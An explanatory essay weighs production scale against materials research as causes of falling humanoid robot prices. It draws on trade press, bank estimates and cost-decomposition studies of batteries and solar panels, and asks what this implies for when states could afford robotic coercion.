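# What made robots cheap, production scale or new materials, and what it means for forecasts of robotic coercion

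## How a robot's cost is built up and the ways it can fall

A legged robot walks on powered joints instead of rolling on wheels. Most on sale are either quadrupeds, which have four legs and roughly the proportions of a dog, or humanoids, which have two legs, two arms and a torso. Chinese companies shipped nearly 90 percent of the world's humanoids in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Humanoid Robots*, a trade-press article on falling prices.

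Those prices have fallen quickly. Unitree Robotics, a Hangzhou company, launched its full-size H1 humanoid in 2023 at 650,000 yuan. Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the company cut the starting price of a later humanoid, the R1, to 29,900 yuan (a little over $4,000).

People in the industry disagree about why costs have fallen. Gasgoo mainly credits Chinese-made parts and rising output. But it also quotes Dong Kai, head of the technology department at the CCID Institute, a research body under China's industry ministry, who says that the cost of parts for robot joints has fallen 30 to 40 percent but that output has not risen enough to support rapid cost cuts. If he is right, something other than volume has caused much of the fall so far. Gasgoo also reports that world humanoid shipments rose from under 2,000 in 2024 to at least 13,000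 in 2025, which casts some doubt on his premise, though 13,000 is still tiny compared with the output of cars or phones.

### The parts and what they cost

Manufacturers call the list of parts in a product, with the cost of each, its bill of materials. The phrase causes trouble in this debate. The "materials" in it are motors, gearboxes and circuit boards, so a lower bill of materials is no evidence that anyone has found a new substance. For a humanoid, McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives these ranges:

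| Part | Share of the bill of materials | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40 to 60% | Move the joints |
| Sensing | 10 to 20% | Cameras, distance and force sensors |
| Computing and control | 10 to 15% | Runs the software and coordinates the joints |
| Structure | 5 to 10% | Frame and limbs |
| Battery | 5 to 10% | Power |

Wiring, cooling and similar items make up the rest.

An actuator is a powered joint. Its electric motor spins fast but with little turning force, so a gearbox, which engineers call a reducer, lowers the speed and increases the force, often by a factor of 30 or 100. A sensor measures the joint's angle, and drive electronics supply the motor's current. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), a study by the consultancy Roland Berger, counts 25 to 35 actuators in a typical humanoid, which is why they are the largest part of its cost.

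Unitree's R1 has 26 joints, according to *宇树宣布大降价，开放现货销售！* (2026), a report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. Gasgoo puts the price of one imported strain-wave reducer, a compact precision gearbox common in robot joints, at 2,000 to 3,000 yuan. Fitting one to every joint would cost at least 52,000 yuan, far more than the whole robot sells for. Chinese equivalents at 800 yuan each would still take up about 70 percent of the list price, before counting motors. A robot at that price needs a different kind of joint, or a maker willing to lose money on it. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026) explains that Unitree builds its joints around a simpler gearbox.

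McKinsey estimates that the parts for a humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000 in total, but this range is too high for the cheapest machines. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate just under $9,000 for Unitree's mid-sized G1. Size explains much of the spread. Roland Berger projects that in 2035 the parts will cost $11,000 for a full-size humanoid and $3,900 for a small one. Actuators and hands together make up about half of that cost for the full-size robot and two-fifths for the small one.

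### Price, cost and margin

Unit cost is what the maker spends to produce one robot, excluding research, selling and administration. Price is what a customer pays for a particular model. The average selling price is the revenue from a product line divided by the number of units sold. Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after subtracting the unit cost.

A firm's average selling price, the price of each model and the cost of making it can move separately. A hypothetical firm sells a large robot for 100,000 yuan that costs 60,000 to make, and a small one for 40,000 that costs 24,000. In its first year it sells 90 large robots and 10 small ones, so its average selling price is 94,000 yuan. In its second year it sells 10 large and 90 small, and the average drops to 46,000. The average has more than halved, although neither model's price or cost has changed and the gross margin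 is 40 percent in both years. If a competitor then appears and the firm cuts the price of the small robot to 30,000 yuan, customers pay a quarter less for it, but it still costs 24,000 to make, so the gross margin on it drops from 40 percent to 20.

The 95 percent drop in price from the H1 to the R1 is mostly a change of product, so comparing the two repeats the first of these confusions on a larger scale. The H1 is about 180 centimetres tall and weighs about 47 kilograms, by Unitree's figures; the R1 is 123 centimetres tall and weighs about 27 kilograms. Gasgoo still lists the H1 above 500,000 yuan. The R1's starting price fell by 25 percent, from 39,900 to 29,900 yuan, but that may overstate the cut, because Gasgoo gives the lower figure as the launch price of a version called the AIR. Competition has also played a part. Unitree has said it lowered prices in 2025 to defend its market share,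 after weighing costs and margins.

### Five routes to a lower unit cost

A maker can lower a robot's price by accepting a thinner margin, but this doesn't lower its unit cost. Unit cost can fall through economies of scale, learning by doing, design changes, parts that other industries have already made cheap, and new materials.

Economies of scale are savings from making more per year. A mould that costs 500,000 yuan adds 5,000 yuan to the cost of each robot if the factory uses it to make 100, and 50 yuan if it makes 10,000. Bigger orders also suit suppliers better. Tan Peng, board secretary of the parts supplier Zhuoyu Technology, said in Yicai Global's *Falling Costs, Converging Hardware Push Humanoid Robot Race Toward AI* that customers used to want custom components, revised them every three to six months and then ordered perhaps a few dozen. In 2026 a first order can be large enough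 to equip 1,000 robots.

A popular argument for scale is that larger shipments spread research spending and the depreciation of production lines over more robots, as Guo Tao, a consultancy researcher, says in a quote in ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). Depreciation is part of unit cost, so spreading it does make each robot cheaper to build. Research spending is not part of unit cost, so spreading it lets a firm charge less and still break even, but cannot explain why robots became cheaper to build.

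Learning by doing lowers costs as experience accumulates, because workers make fewer mistakes and engineers find out which tests they can skip. A factory that halves production loses its savings from scale at once but keeps most of what its staff have learned. *Unitree Robotics unveils G1 humanoid for $16k* (Oitzman, 2024) reports Unitree's claim that its past design and production experience had led to better performance at lower cost. The company gave no figures, and it was promoting a new product, so it had reason to overstate the gains.

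In the same interview, Unitree described design change, which means altering the robot so that it needs fewer or smaller parts. The company said it had cut the number of wires, chips and screws. The G1 is also far shorter than the H1, so it can use smaller motors. A firm can make such savings on the first unit, before it reaches any production scale.

Robot makers benefit from other industries' economies of scale when they use the same parts. McKinsey finds that motors, power electronics, permanent magnets and bearings overlap with the supply chain for electric cars, and Guo says that robot makers can source more than half of their core components there. Even a start-up that builds fifty robots a year can buy battery cells from factories built to supply carmakers. But six-axis force sensors, which measure push and twist at a wrist or ankle, have no comparable mass market, and McKinsey expects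 them to stay scarce.

A new material is a substance or chemistry that the product has not contained before, rather than a cheaper or better-made version of a familiar one. Gasgoo gives the example of the Bumi, a humanoid from Noetix Robotics with a promotional price of 9,998 yuan, whose maker used composites extensively to keep it light and cheap. It is unclear how much the composites saved, because the Bumi is also only 94 centimetres tall and Noetix designed its own controllers and motor systems, which may also have lowered the cost. New materials can also raise costs. Roland Berger points to PEEK, a strong, light plastic that aerospace and medical manufacturers already use and that costs five to ten times as much as ordinary industrial plastics. It saves money only if lighter limbs allow smaller motors and batteries.

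Some cases are hard to classify. The strong magnets in robot motors are usually an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron, and magnet makers often add a little dysprosium, a scarce element, so that the magnet keeps its strength when the motor runs hot. If a laboratory found a way to get the same heat resistance with half the dysprosium, motors would still contain the same alloy, so under the definition above this would be a design change to a known material. But the saving would come from materials research, and anyone deciding whether to fund such research would want to count it.

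The magnet fits two categories because "design change" describes what changed in the product and "materials research" describes the work that led to it. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik separated the two in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018), a study of forty years of falling solar-panel costs. They first measured how much each physical change had saved, such as making cells that convert more sunlight into electricity, and then asked whether the change came from research, learning by doing or scale. Public and private research was the largest cause over the whole period, but economies of scale were nearly as important after 2001. Humanoid robots have been sold for only a few years, so there is much less data for a similar study.

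### The learning curve and its limits

Forecasters often fold all of this into one formula, the learning curve, also known as the experience curve:

cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit, and *b* sets how steeply cost falls as the total number made rises. Each doubling of that total multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, meaning the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). When *b* is 0.32, the learning rate is 20 percent. At that rate, a robot that cost 100,000 yuan when its maker had built 1,000 would cost 80,000 yuan at 2,000 units, 64,000 at 4,000 and 51,200 at 8,000. The pattern is also called Wright's law, after the author who noticed it in aircraft production in 1936, according to *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017).

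The usual reasoning is that producers gain experience as output grows, and use it to find improvements that lower cost. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) describes this reasoning but separates the plot of cost against cumulative output from any theory of why it slopes. This is sensible because quite different causes can produce the same slope.

Suppose that the total number of robots ever built doubles every year, and that their cost falls 20 percent every year purely because carmakers keep improving electric motors. Even if robot makers learn nothing, a plot of cost against cumulative output will exactly follow a learning curve with a rate of 20 percent. More generally, if cumulative output grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as e^(−mt), then eliminating the time *t* leaves cost proportional to cumulative output raised to the power −m/g, which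 is the learning-curve formula with *b* equal to m/g. Sahal pointed this out in 1979. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that cumulative output in real industries tends to grow smoothly, so researchers can seldom separate the effect of experience from the passage of time.

Falling costs can also raise output, since cheaper robots sell better. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production in the Second World War, when the war largely set the demand for bombers and ships regardless of cost, and output changed abruptly enough to separate its effect from the time trend. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to growing experience and half to progress that would have happened anyway. If robots followed the same split, which is a guess, and their costs fell 20 percent with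 each doubling of cumulative output, the extra output alone would have caused a fall of only about 11 percent. Curves for robots also often have to use selling prices, because few makers publish unit costs, so they partly reflect changes in profit margins and in the mix of models sold.

Both explanations give similar forecasts if you extend a steady trend by only a year or two. The choice between them matters a great deal if a large buyer places an order far above the trend and expects the cost to fall in response.

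### Why cost might set a date

A government could be that buyer. Robotic coercion means using machines in place of police or soldiers to watch, block, disperse or detain people. Doing this across a whole country would take a great many machines, so cost is one of the first constraints. 100,000 humanoids would cost 65 billion yuan at the H1's launch price and about 3 billion at the R1's current price. But the R1 is a much less capable robot, and at 27 kilograms it probably couldn't detain an adult.

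If a robot that could do the job exists and expense is the only obstacle, the date it comes into use depends on how fast its unit cost falls. A state could bring that date forward by ordering in bulk, provided that higher production volume causes the fall. If the cost won't fall until someone finds a better battery or a magnet free of scarce elements, bulk orders would do little and the date would depend on research. The purchase price may also be the smaller part of the expense. When Knuhtsen and colleagues calculated whether a G1 could pay for itself in a warehouse, they assumed that it would last two years and that a person would steer it remotely the whole time. Under the same assumptions, a police force would still need human operators for its robots.

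## The case that production scale made robots cheap

China's state-run Global Times says humanoids became cheap mainly because factories now make far more of them, which it calls the "release of scale effect". It argues that makers used to build so few robots that sales could hardly cover research spending, and that average costs fell sharply as yearly output rose from a few thousand to tens of thousands. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper that every segment of the supply chain contributes savings.

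### Prices and shipments since 2023

Jiang Qingsong, a senior vice president at the robot maker AgiBot, recalls in NetEase's *Unitree Leads Price War as Robotics Industry Eyes Mass Adoption* that two years earlier nearly all Chinese humanoids stood about 1.7 metres tall and often cost more than 400,000 yuan. Small models then came to dominate the low end of the market. Li and Woo (2025) report in *China’s Unitree prices new humanoid robot at deep discount to 2024 model* that Unitree's R1 launched at 39,900 yuan, compared with 99,000 for the G1 a year earlier, and attribute the difference to lower manufacturing costs. That October a rival, Booster Robotics, sold out the first batch of its 29,900-yuan K1 in 20 minutes.

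Full-size robots became cheaper too. The Shenzhen company UBTECH and a Beijing research centre offered the 170-centimetre Tien Kung from 299,000 yuan, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH’s full-size research-grade humanoid robot to hit market in Q2* (2025). *China builds 85% of the world’s humanoids robots for cheap at scale* (Chan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 another Shenzhen firm, EngineAI, was selling a basic edition of its full-size humanoid for 180,000 yuan.

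| Date | Robot | Height | Price (yuan) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Unitree H1 | 180 cm | 650,000 | NetEase |
| 2024 | Unitree G1 | about 130 cm | 99,000 | Li and Woo |
| March 2025 | Tien Kung | 170 cm | 299,000 | Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission |
| July 2025 | Unitree R1 | 123 cm | 39,900 | Li and Woo |
| October 2025 | Noetix Bumi | 94 cm | 9,998 | NetEase |
| 2025 (average) | Leju Kuavo series | various | 308,100 | ECNS |
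| June 2026 | EngineAI, basic edition | full-size | 180,000 | Chan |
| June 2026 | Unitree R1 | 123 cm | 29,900 | Xinhua |

Full-size robots are the fairest comparison. The cheapest model in the table cost 650,000 yuan in 2023, and the cheapest in 2026 cost 180,000, which is 72 percent less, though different companies make the two and a basic edition may leave out a lot. The average price of Leju Robotics' Kuavo series fell by nearly 26 percent in 2025, which implies an average of about 416,000 yuan in 2024.

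Prices at the bottom of the market are harder to interpret because the cheap robots do less. CNX Software's *$5,900 Unitree R1 is an ultra-lightweight, customizable humanoid robot* (2025) notes that the R1 lacks working hands. According to Unitree's price list, the cheapest version, the R1 AIR, has 20 joints and cannot move its waist or head, while the standard R1 has 26 joints. Jiang goes further and says that "the cost of robots entering factories and households has not actually decreased." AgiBot competes with Unitree, so he has some reason to play down Unitree's price cuts.

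EngineAI's chief executive, Zhao Tongyang, contradicts him. In August 2026 Zhao said that a humanoid for factory or household work now costs less than 100,000 yuan, down from more than a million three years earlier, according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). His starting figure is well above the H1's launch price, so it exaggerates the fall. It is also unclear whether he meant the selling price or the unit cost. If he meant the unit cost of the model that sold for 180,000 yuan in June, EngineAI's gross margin on it was at least 44 percent.

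Shipments rose steeply over the same period, but estimates differ. GGII, a Chinese industry data firm, counted 14,400 humanoids shipped in China in 2025, according to ECNS. Global Times reports that figure as 84.7 percent of the world total, which would put the total at about 17,000. The research firm Omdia counted only a little over 13,000 worldwide.

The gap probably comes from what each firm counts. Global Times describes the 14,400 first as shipments and then as a share of world production, but a robot that has been built may still be in a warehouse. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) criticizes coverage of the industry for routinely mixing up orders, robots built and robots delivered. Some makers also put a humanoid upper body on wheels, and some trackers may count those machines while others don't. Trackers also often had to estimate. In January 2026,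 Unitree (2026) said that it had never published 2025 sales data, that the figures in circulation were wrong, and that its actual shipments were more than 5,500.

The growth rate of shipments is more certain than their number. Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) puts world shipments at 3,000 in 2024 and 20,000 in 2025, and even Omdia's lower count for 2025 is more than four times the bank's figure for 2024. So the argument from scale doesn't depend on which count is right.

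The timing of the price cuts is a problem for the scale explanation. Unitree priced the G1 at 99,000 yuan in 2024, when worldwide sales of humanoids were perhaps 3,000, and the Tien Kung went below 300,000 yuan in March 2025, before most of that year's robots were built. The 2025 surge in production can't have caused either price, though it could have helped with later cuts, such as the R1's in June 2026. Supporters of the scale view can also answer that firms set low prices because they expect high volume. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, described roughly this strategy to Cheng (2025), in *Unitree cuts robot prices for wider mkt penetration*, saying that the R1's price was meant to lower the barrier for buyers and stimulate demand. In that case, though, any saving in unit cost came after the low price.

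### How larger output lowers cost

The savings from spreading fixed costs shrink as output grows. Suppose a production line costs 50 million yuan and lasts five years, or 10 million yuan a year regardless of output. At 500 robots a year, the line adds 20,000 yuan to the cost of each robot. At 5,000 it adds 2,000 yuan, and at 50,000, if the line could build that many, it adds 200. The first tenfold increase saves 18,000 yuan per robot, and the second saves 1,800. A firm of Unitree's size may therefore have made most of these savings already.

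Larger orders also change how suppliers make parts. *Humanoid Robot*, a Goldman Sachs research report (Du and Isayama, 2024), gives the example of a screw that turns a motor's rotation into straight-line movement. The screw's cost fell sharply when suppliers began cutting it mechanically instead of eroding the metal with electric sparks. A supplier has to recover the cost of new tooling, so it is more likely to switch for an order of thousands of screws than for an order of a few dozen.

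But a shortage of manufacturing equipment can keep higher volume from lowering prices. The planetary roller screw, a stronger type that Tesla uses in its Optimus humanoid, takes an hour or more to make and requires high-precision grinding machines. Du and Isayama found that 95 percent of this equipment came from suppliers outside China that could not quickly make more. Several Chinese manufacturers told them that mass production would reduce the screw's cost, but until more grinding machines arrive, a jump in orders could instead raise its price.

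Standard designs make large orders possible. If five robot makers accept the same joint, a supplier can make it for all of them on one production line. Bank of America Institute estimates that the parts for a pilot-stage humanoid cost $90,000 to $100,000 and says that standardising specifications has already cut costs considerably. But China published its first national standards for the humanoid industry only in March 2026, so those can't explain the earlier price falls.

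A growing market then draws in rival suppliers. Interesting Engineering reports that Japan's Harmonic Drive Systems still holds 80 to 85 percent of the world market for strain-wave reducers, but that its Chinese competitor Leaderdrive has grown from almost nothing to about 10 percent within a few years. Leaderdrive is adding capacity for another million reducers a year. At 20 to 40 per robot, that would equip 25,000 to 50,000 humanoids, more than the world shipped in 2025 by any of the counts above. The need to fill that capacity gives Leaderdrive a strong reason to offer low prices.

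Guo Tao, the consultancy researcher who also credits larger shipments, told ECNS that Chinese suppliers' progress in reducers and servo systems had lowered purchasing costs across the industry. (A servo system is a motor with the sensor and electronics that hold it at a commanded position.) How much of this reduction is due to scale is debatable. Leaderdrive would be unlikely to build a large factory without expecting large orders. But a second supplier also limits what the first can charge, so robot makers would pay less even if they bought no more reducers than before.

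Competition leads robot makers to pass the savings on to customers. China had more than 140 humanoid manufacturers offering over 330 models in 2025, by the industry ministry's count. In theory, lower prices then attract more buyers and the cycle repeats.

### What the banks estimate

People on all sides of this debate quote cost estimates from three American investment banks. The estimates come from models rather than audited accounts, and the banks earn money from investors and the companies they write about. Goldman Sachs opens its report with a warning that it seeks business from companies it covers and may have a conflict of interest. Morgan Stanley's public summary ends with an invitation for readers to ask their Morgan Stanley representative for the full version.

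Goldman's estimate, the oldest of the three, dates from January 2024. Du and Isayama estimated that the cost of parts for a high-specification humanoid had fallen from about $250,000 to $150,000 within a year, a drop of 40 percent where they had expected 15 to 20. For the simplest robots, they estimated a fall from $50,000 to $30,000. They attributed the drop mainly to a wider choice of cheaper components, where earlier machines had used the best-performing parts available to laboratories, and then to better designs and manufacturing techniques. They did not credit volume. World shipments were still tiny, so the 40 percent drop is poor evidence for scale, though it is often cited as such. Some of the drop may also reflect a lower specification.

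Goldman has since moved towards the scale view. A later note, which the Danish business weekly Økonomisk Ugebrev excerpts in *Stor analyse fra Goldman*, calls scale "the primary driver of savings". According to the same note, factories buy slowly, with a customer typically testing fewer than 50 robots and spending around 12 months validating them before placing pilot orders of 50 to 100. Industrial orders evidently account for little of the production scale so far. Interesting Engineering, citing Unitree's prospectus, reports that 70 to 74 percent of the company's 2025 humanoids went to universities and research institutions and about 9 percent to industrial use.

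Bank of America makes the case most directly. Its analysts put the parts for a China-built humanoid at $35,000 in 2025 and expect scale and better component design to bring that below $17,000 by 2030. Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Could Cost Just $13,000 by 2035* reports the bank's longer-range estimate as $13,000 to $17,000 between 2030 and 2035, and adds that the $35,000 estimate is for a robot with mostly Chinese components. The modeled robot is fairly capable, with dexterous hands making up 19 percent of its projected cost in 2030, so it is not comparable to an R1.

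The bank's shipment projections imply that the total number of humanoids ever built will grow about 126-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2030, or about seven doublings. By a rough calculation, the cost of parts would halve over that period at a modest learning rate of about 10 percent (a 10 percent fall in cost with each doubling), even if experience alone lowered it. If total output grew only tenfold, the same rate would bring the cost of parts down to about $25,000. The forecast therefore depends mainly on people buying millions of robots.

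Morgan Stanley's numbers are the most confusing, because the bank's starting point dropped sharply within a year. Its *Humanoids* (2025) puts the cost of one humanoid in high-income countries at around $200,000 in 2024, falling to $150,000 by 2028 and $50,000 by 2050 as technology advances and production grows. It says the price could fall to $15,000 by 2050 in lower-income countries that rely more on Chinese suppliers. A year later, according to Chan, the bank estimated an average price of $46,000 in 2025, falling to $21,000 by 2050.

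Writers who stress China's advantage usually quote a different pair of Morgan Stanley figures. Trader Joe (2026), in the investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2*, repeats a claim that the parts for a humanoid cost about $46,000 in 2025 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them. China AI Dispatch's *The Floor* (2026) gives $46,000 and $131,000 for Tesla's Optimus without naming Morgan Stanley. The bank's public summary contains none of these figures. The $46,000 is also suspicious because Chan reports it as an average selling price. If the parts alone cost that much, makers charging that price would have nothing left for assembly.

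A large gap between Chinese and other suppliers is still plausible. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* estimates that an identical industrial robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. But such a gap doesn't show that making more humanoids made them cheap, because the comparison changes only the suppliers, many of which grew large by serving carmakers.

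### Price war, subsidy and unsold stock

Prices can also fall because firms have built more robots than buyers want. Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, warned of a bubble and pointed to very similar robots from more than 150 companies. More than half of the companies were start-ups or newcomers from other industries, an agency spokeswoman said, according to Space Daily. She welcomed the innovation but feared that "highly repetitive" products would squeeze out research.

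There is plenty of evidence of spare capacity in 2026. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up that sells a $99,000 humanoid, told Chan that it had about 1,000 orders, had made a few hundred robots and could deliver 5,000 within the year. Reuters found that production capacity exceeded demand across the industry, that important companies depended on state subsidies and that prices were still falling, according to a summary of *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. A June 2026 headline in 每日经济新闻 described sellers clearing humanoids at "50,000 yuan a truckload", a year after buyers had paid nearly a million yuan and queued to pre-order.

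Spare capacity weakens the scale argument. If the production line in the earlier example can build 5,000 robots but the maker sells only 1,000, the line adds 10,000 yuan to the cost of each one instead of the planned 2,000. The maker may then cut its price to use the spare capacity, so customers see a cheaper robot even though the unit cost is higher than planned.

Rental fees show how far a glut alone can move a price. At the start of 2025, a popular humanoid rented for tens of thousands of yuan a day in China. By early 2026 the fee had dropped to 2,000 or 3,000. The Bulgarian news site Taralej reported that fees have since fallen below 1,000 for many robots, and to 289 on some platforms, because more firms are offering them and audiences have tired of watching them dance. The total fall of more than 90 percent is much too large for cheaper manufacturing to explain, since the R1's purchase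 price fell by only a quarter in the year after its launch.

Some parts makers are under similar pressure. Liao (2026), in *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*, reports that competition has halved the cost of robot hands, while prices for high-precision components have held up. If volume were the main reason prices fell, precision parts should have become cheaper too, unless their makers lack the machines to expand production. The roller screw suggests that some makers do lack those machines.

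Still, the price war can't fully explain the low prices. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) cites Morgan Stanley analysts as saying that Unitree kept a gross margin of roughly 60 percent even as its average price dropped to about $25,000. At that margin, Unitree wasn't selling below cost. Smaller rivals may have thinner margins. Noetix's founder says that tight control of gross margins is one reason the Bumi is so cheap, which suggests that the company earns little on each one.

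Different kinds of subsidy affect the scale argument differently. During a shopping festival in June 2026, the Bumi sold for 9,118 yuan after government subsidies and platform discounts, according to Humanoid Guide's *China humanoid prices plunge as Unitree cites 72% drop*. That was about 9 percent below the list price, but the reductions didn't lower the cost of making the robot. State purchases do add to production, so they bring whatever savings come from scale, even when the state is buying for political reasons. Morgan Stanley told Chan that state-owned enterprises placed many of the humanoid orders of 2025, which were worth more than 2 billion yuan. In 2026 State Grid, the national electricity company, ordered 6.8 billion yuan's worth of humanoids and other robots, according to The Business Times' *‘How many will survive?’*.

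The price a government would pay for 100,000 humanoids therefore depends on why they are cheap. If low prices come from large output, the order would push them lower. If they come from discounts on unsold stock, the order would be several times larger than that stock, and the discounts would end.

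## The case that materials research made robots cheap

Even a firm that builds a humanoid entirely from catalogue parts depends on materials research, most of it decades old. Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991. The magnets in most robot motors use an alloy that two researchers discovered independently in the early 1980s. On the materials view, robot makers can buy light, cheap components today because chemists and metallurgists worked on them long before anyone built humanoids in quantity, and larger factories then produced more of what that research had made possible.

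The best evidence for this view concerns batteries. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, credited research with more than half of the fall in the cost of lithium-ion cells between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. Earlier analysts had mostly fitted learning curves, which make it as hard to separate causes for batteries as for robots. Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, found that cell prices fell about 20 percent with each doubling of the total market, 13 percent with each year, and 40 percent with each doubling of battery patent filings.

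### Dividing a fall in cost among its causes

To separate the causes, Ziegler and colleagues used a method that Kavlak and colleagues had developed for solar panels. It starts with a cost equation, which divides a product's cost among its components and expresses each component's cost as quantities multiplied together. The cost of a robot's magnets, for example, could simply be their mass times their price per kilogram.

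Suppose a robot's magnets weigh 1 kilogram and cost 80 dollars per kilogram. A few years later, the robot needs only 0.5 kilograms, at 60 dollars per kilogram. (These numbers are invented.) Their total cost has fallen from 80 dollars to 30, partly because the robot needs less magnet material and partly because the price per kilogram is lower.

Changing one variable at a time gives an answer that depends on the order. Halving the mass first saves 40 dollars, and the price cut then saves another 10. Cutting the price first saves 20 dollars, and halving the mass then saves 30. The method gets around this by using the logarithmic mean of the old and new costs:

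L = (80 − 30) / (ln 80 − ln 30) ≈ 51 dollars

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Each variable's contribution is L multiplied by the logarithm of its old value divided by its new one:

mass: 51 × ln(1 / 0.5) ≈ 35 dollars

price: 51 × ln(80 / 60) ≈ 15 dollars

The two contributions add up to the full 50 dollars. The method in effect assumes that mass and price fell together, each at a steady percentage rate, and adds up the savings from each decline along the way.

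The equation for a battery cell has twelve components, and some variables affect several of them. For example, if a can of fixed size holds more charge, the maker spends less on cans, foil and labour for each unit of energy stored. The method adds up these savings and attributes them all to the extra charge.

Ziegler and colleagues then assigned each variable to a broader cause, which took judgement, unlike the arithmetic. They counted a change as research if it needed a laboratory or a pilot production line, and as learning by doing only if it came from routine commercial production.

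### What made battery cells cheaper

The study compares cylindrical cells of one standard size, 18 millimetres wide and 65 long, all designed to store as much energy as possible. Its authors gathered about 15,000 data points from some 280 references, including legal filings, according to MIT News. They estimated that making such a cell cost about 810 dollars per kilowatt-hour of storage in 1995–2000 and about 210 in 2010–2015, after adjusting for inflation. These were the largest contributions to the fall:

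| What changed | Share of the fall | Range, given uncertain data |
|---|---|---|
| More charge in a cell of the same size | 38% | 34 to 43% |
| Cheaper cathode materials | 18% | 14 to 22% |
| Lower non-material costs (labour, equipment, electricity) | 14% | 1 to 26% |

The cathode is the cell's positive electrode and its most expensive component. Its capacity in a standard-size cell nearly doubled, from 1.7 to 3.1 ampere-hours. The price of its main material fell from 87 to 40 dollars per kilogram, partly because manufacturers replaced some of the cobalt with cheaper metals such as nickel and manganese.

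Of the broader causes, research accounted for 54 percent of the fall in cost, economies of scale for nearly 30 percent and learning by doing for 2 percent. The remaining 14 percent came from causes the authors could not assign to any of these, such as changes in metal prices. Chemistry and materials science made up more than nine-tenths of the research share, or about half of the total. The entire fall came after lithium-ion cells had reached the market, when some analysts had expected research to matter less.

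The ranking of these causes is more certain than their percentage shares. Cathode materials became cheaper for several reasons, so Ziegler and colleagues split that saving equally between research, scale and other causes, and did the same for the active material of the negative electrode, or anode. They then tried extreme alternatives, such as crediting the whole saving to scale, and research remained the largest cause in 98 percent of the combinations. By a rough calculation from their figures, the share for research could be anywhere from about 45 to 70 percent, and the share for scale from about 20 to 45 percent.

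The figure for learning by doing is small partly because of how the study defines it. Japanese firms made most of the early cells, and they often kept research and production close together. If their engineers solved a problem on a pilot line, the study counts the solution as research. An economist with a broader definition of learning by doing would move some of the 54 percent from research to that category.

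A more serious objection is that battery makers mostly refined existing chemistries. In both periods, the high-energy cells that the study compares had graphite anodes, and the liquid between the electrodes was almost always the same lithium salt in similar solvents. The cathode did change, from lithium cobalt oxide in the early cells to mixed oxides with much less cobalt in many later ones. Those oxides arguably count as new materials, since the product had not contained them before.

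According to the study's data, each gram of the better cathode material held nearly 30 percent more charge, but manufacturers also fitted 40 percent more of it into each can, with help from thinner foils and better pressing of the electrodes. By the logarithmic method, the higher charge per gram accounts for about 16 percent of the total fall in cost. Ziegler and colleagues attributed a third of the saving from cheaper cathode material to research, and adding that third brings the figure to about 22 percent.

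This is well under the half they credit to chemistry and materials science. They assigned 90 percent of the rise in cathode capacity to that category, including much of the gain from tighter packing, and tested only alternatives between 85 and 95 percent. If they had counted only the gain in charge per gram, the category's share would have fallen from about 50 percent to about 40. Materials research still did a great deal to make batteries cheap, but discovering new substances was the smaller part of that work.

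### How the role of scale changed in solar panels

Solar panels show that the balance between causes can shift as an industry matures. From 1980 to 2012, Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59 percent of the fall in the cost of solar modules to research, 22 percent to economies of scale and 7 percent to learning by doing. These totals are similar to the battery results, but they hide a large change after 2001:

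| | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per watt, start to end | $29.07 to $4.08 | $4.08 to $1.08 |
| Share of the fall from higher efficiency | 24% | 12% |
| Share of the fall from larger plants | 8% | 36% |
| Saving per watt from larger plants | $2.07 | $1.08 |

A typical factory could make 1 megawatt of solar panels a year in 1980, 13 megawatts in 2001 and 1,000 megawatts in 2012. Yet larger plants saved fewer dollars per watt between 2001 and 2012 than between 1980 and 2001. They accounted for a larger share of the fall in cost in the later period because research had already removed most of the cost, and the savings from better cells and thinner silicon shrank even faster than those from larger plants.

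Battery costs may have followed the same path as solar after 2015. Ziegler and colleagues ended their study there because they had too few reliable figures for later years, and they left open whether scale would become the main cause of falling battery costs, as it nearly did for solar. Humanoid prices fell mostly after 2023, so the study doesn't directly cover cells made during those years.

The study's equation for the savings from larger battery plants assumes that a tenfold increase in plant size halves non-material costs, which made up 20 percent of the cost of a cell in the early 2010s. The increase would therefore save about 21 of the 210 dollars per kilowatt-hour. Scale could have saved much more than that only by making materials cheaper, through bulk orders and larger suppliers. That is quite possible, since the study attributes part of the earlier fall in material prices to scale.

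Research and sales are also hard to separate as causes, because companies fund much of their research in the hope of selling more. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the solar market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, caused about 60 percent of the fall in module costs. They added half of the research share to the shares for scale and learning, assuming that private firms did about half of the research. Even if private research had achieved nothing, the figure would be roughly a third. If robot makers do the same, a large government order could lead to new research as well as more production.

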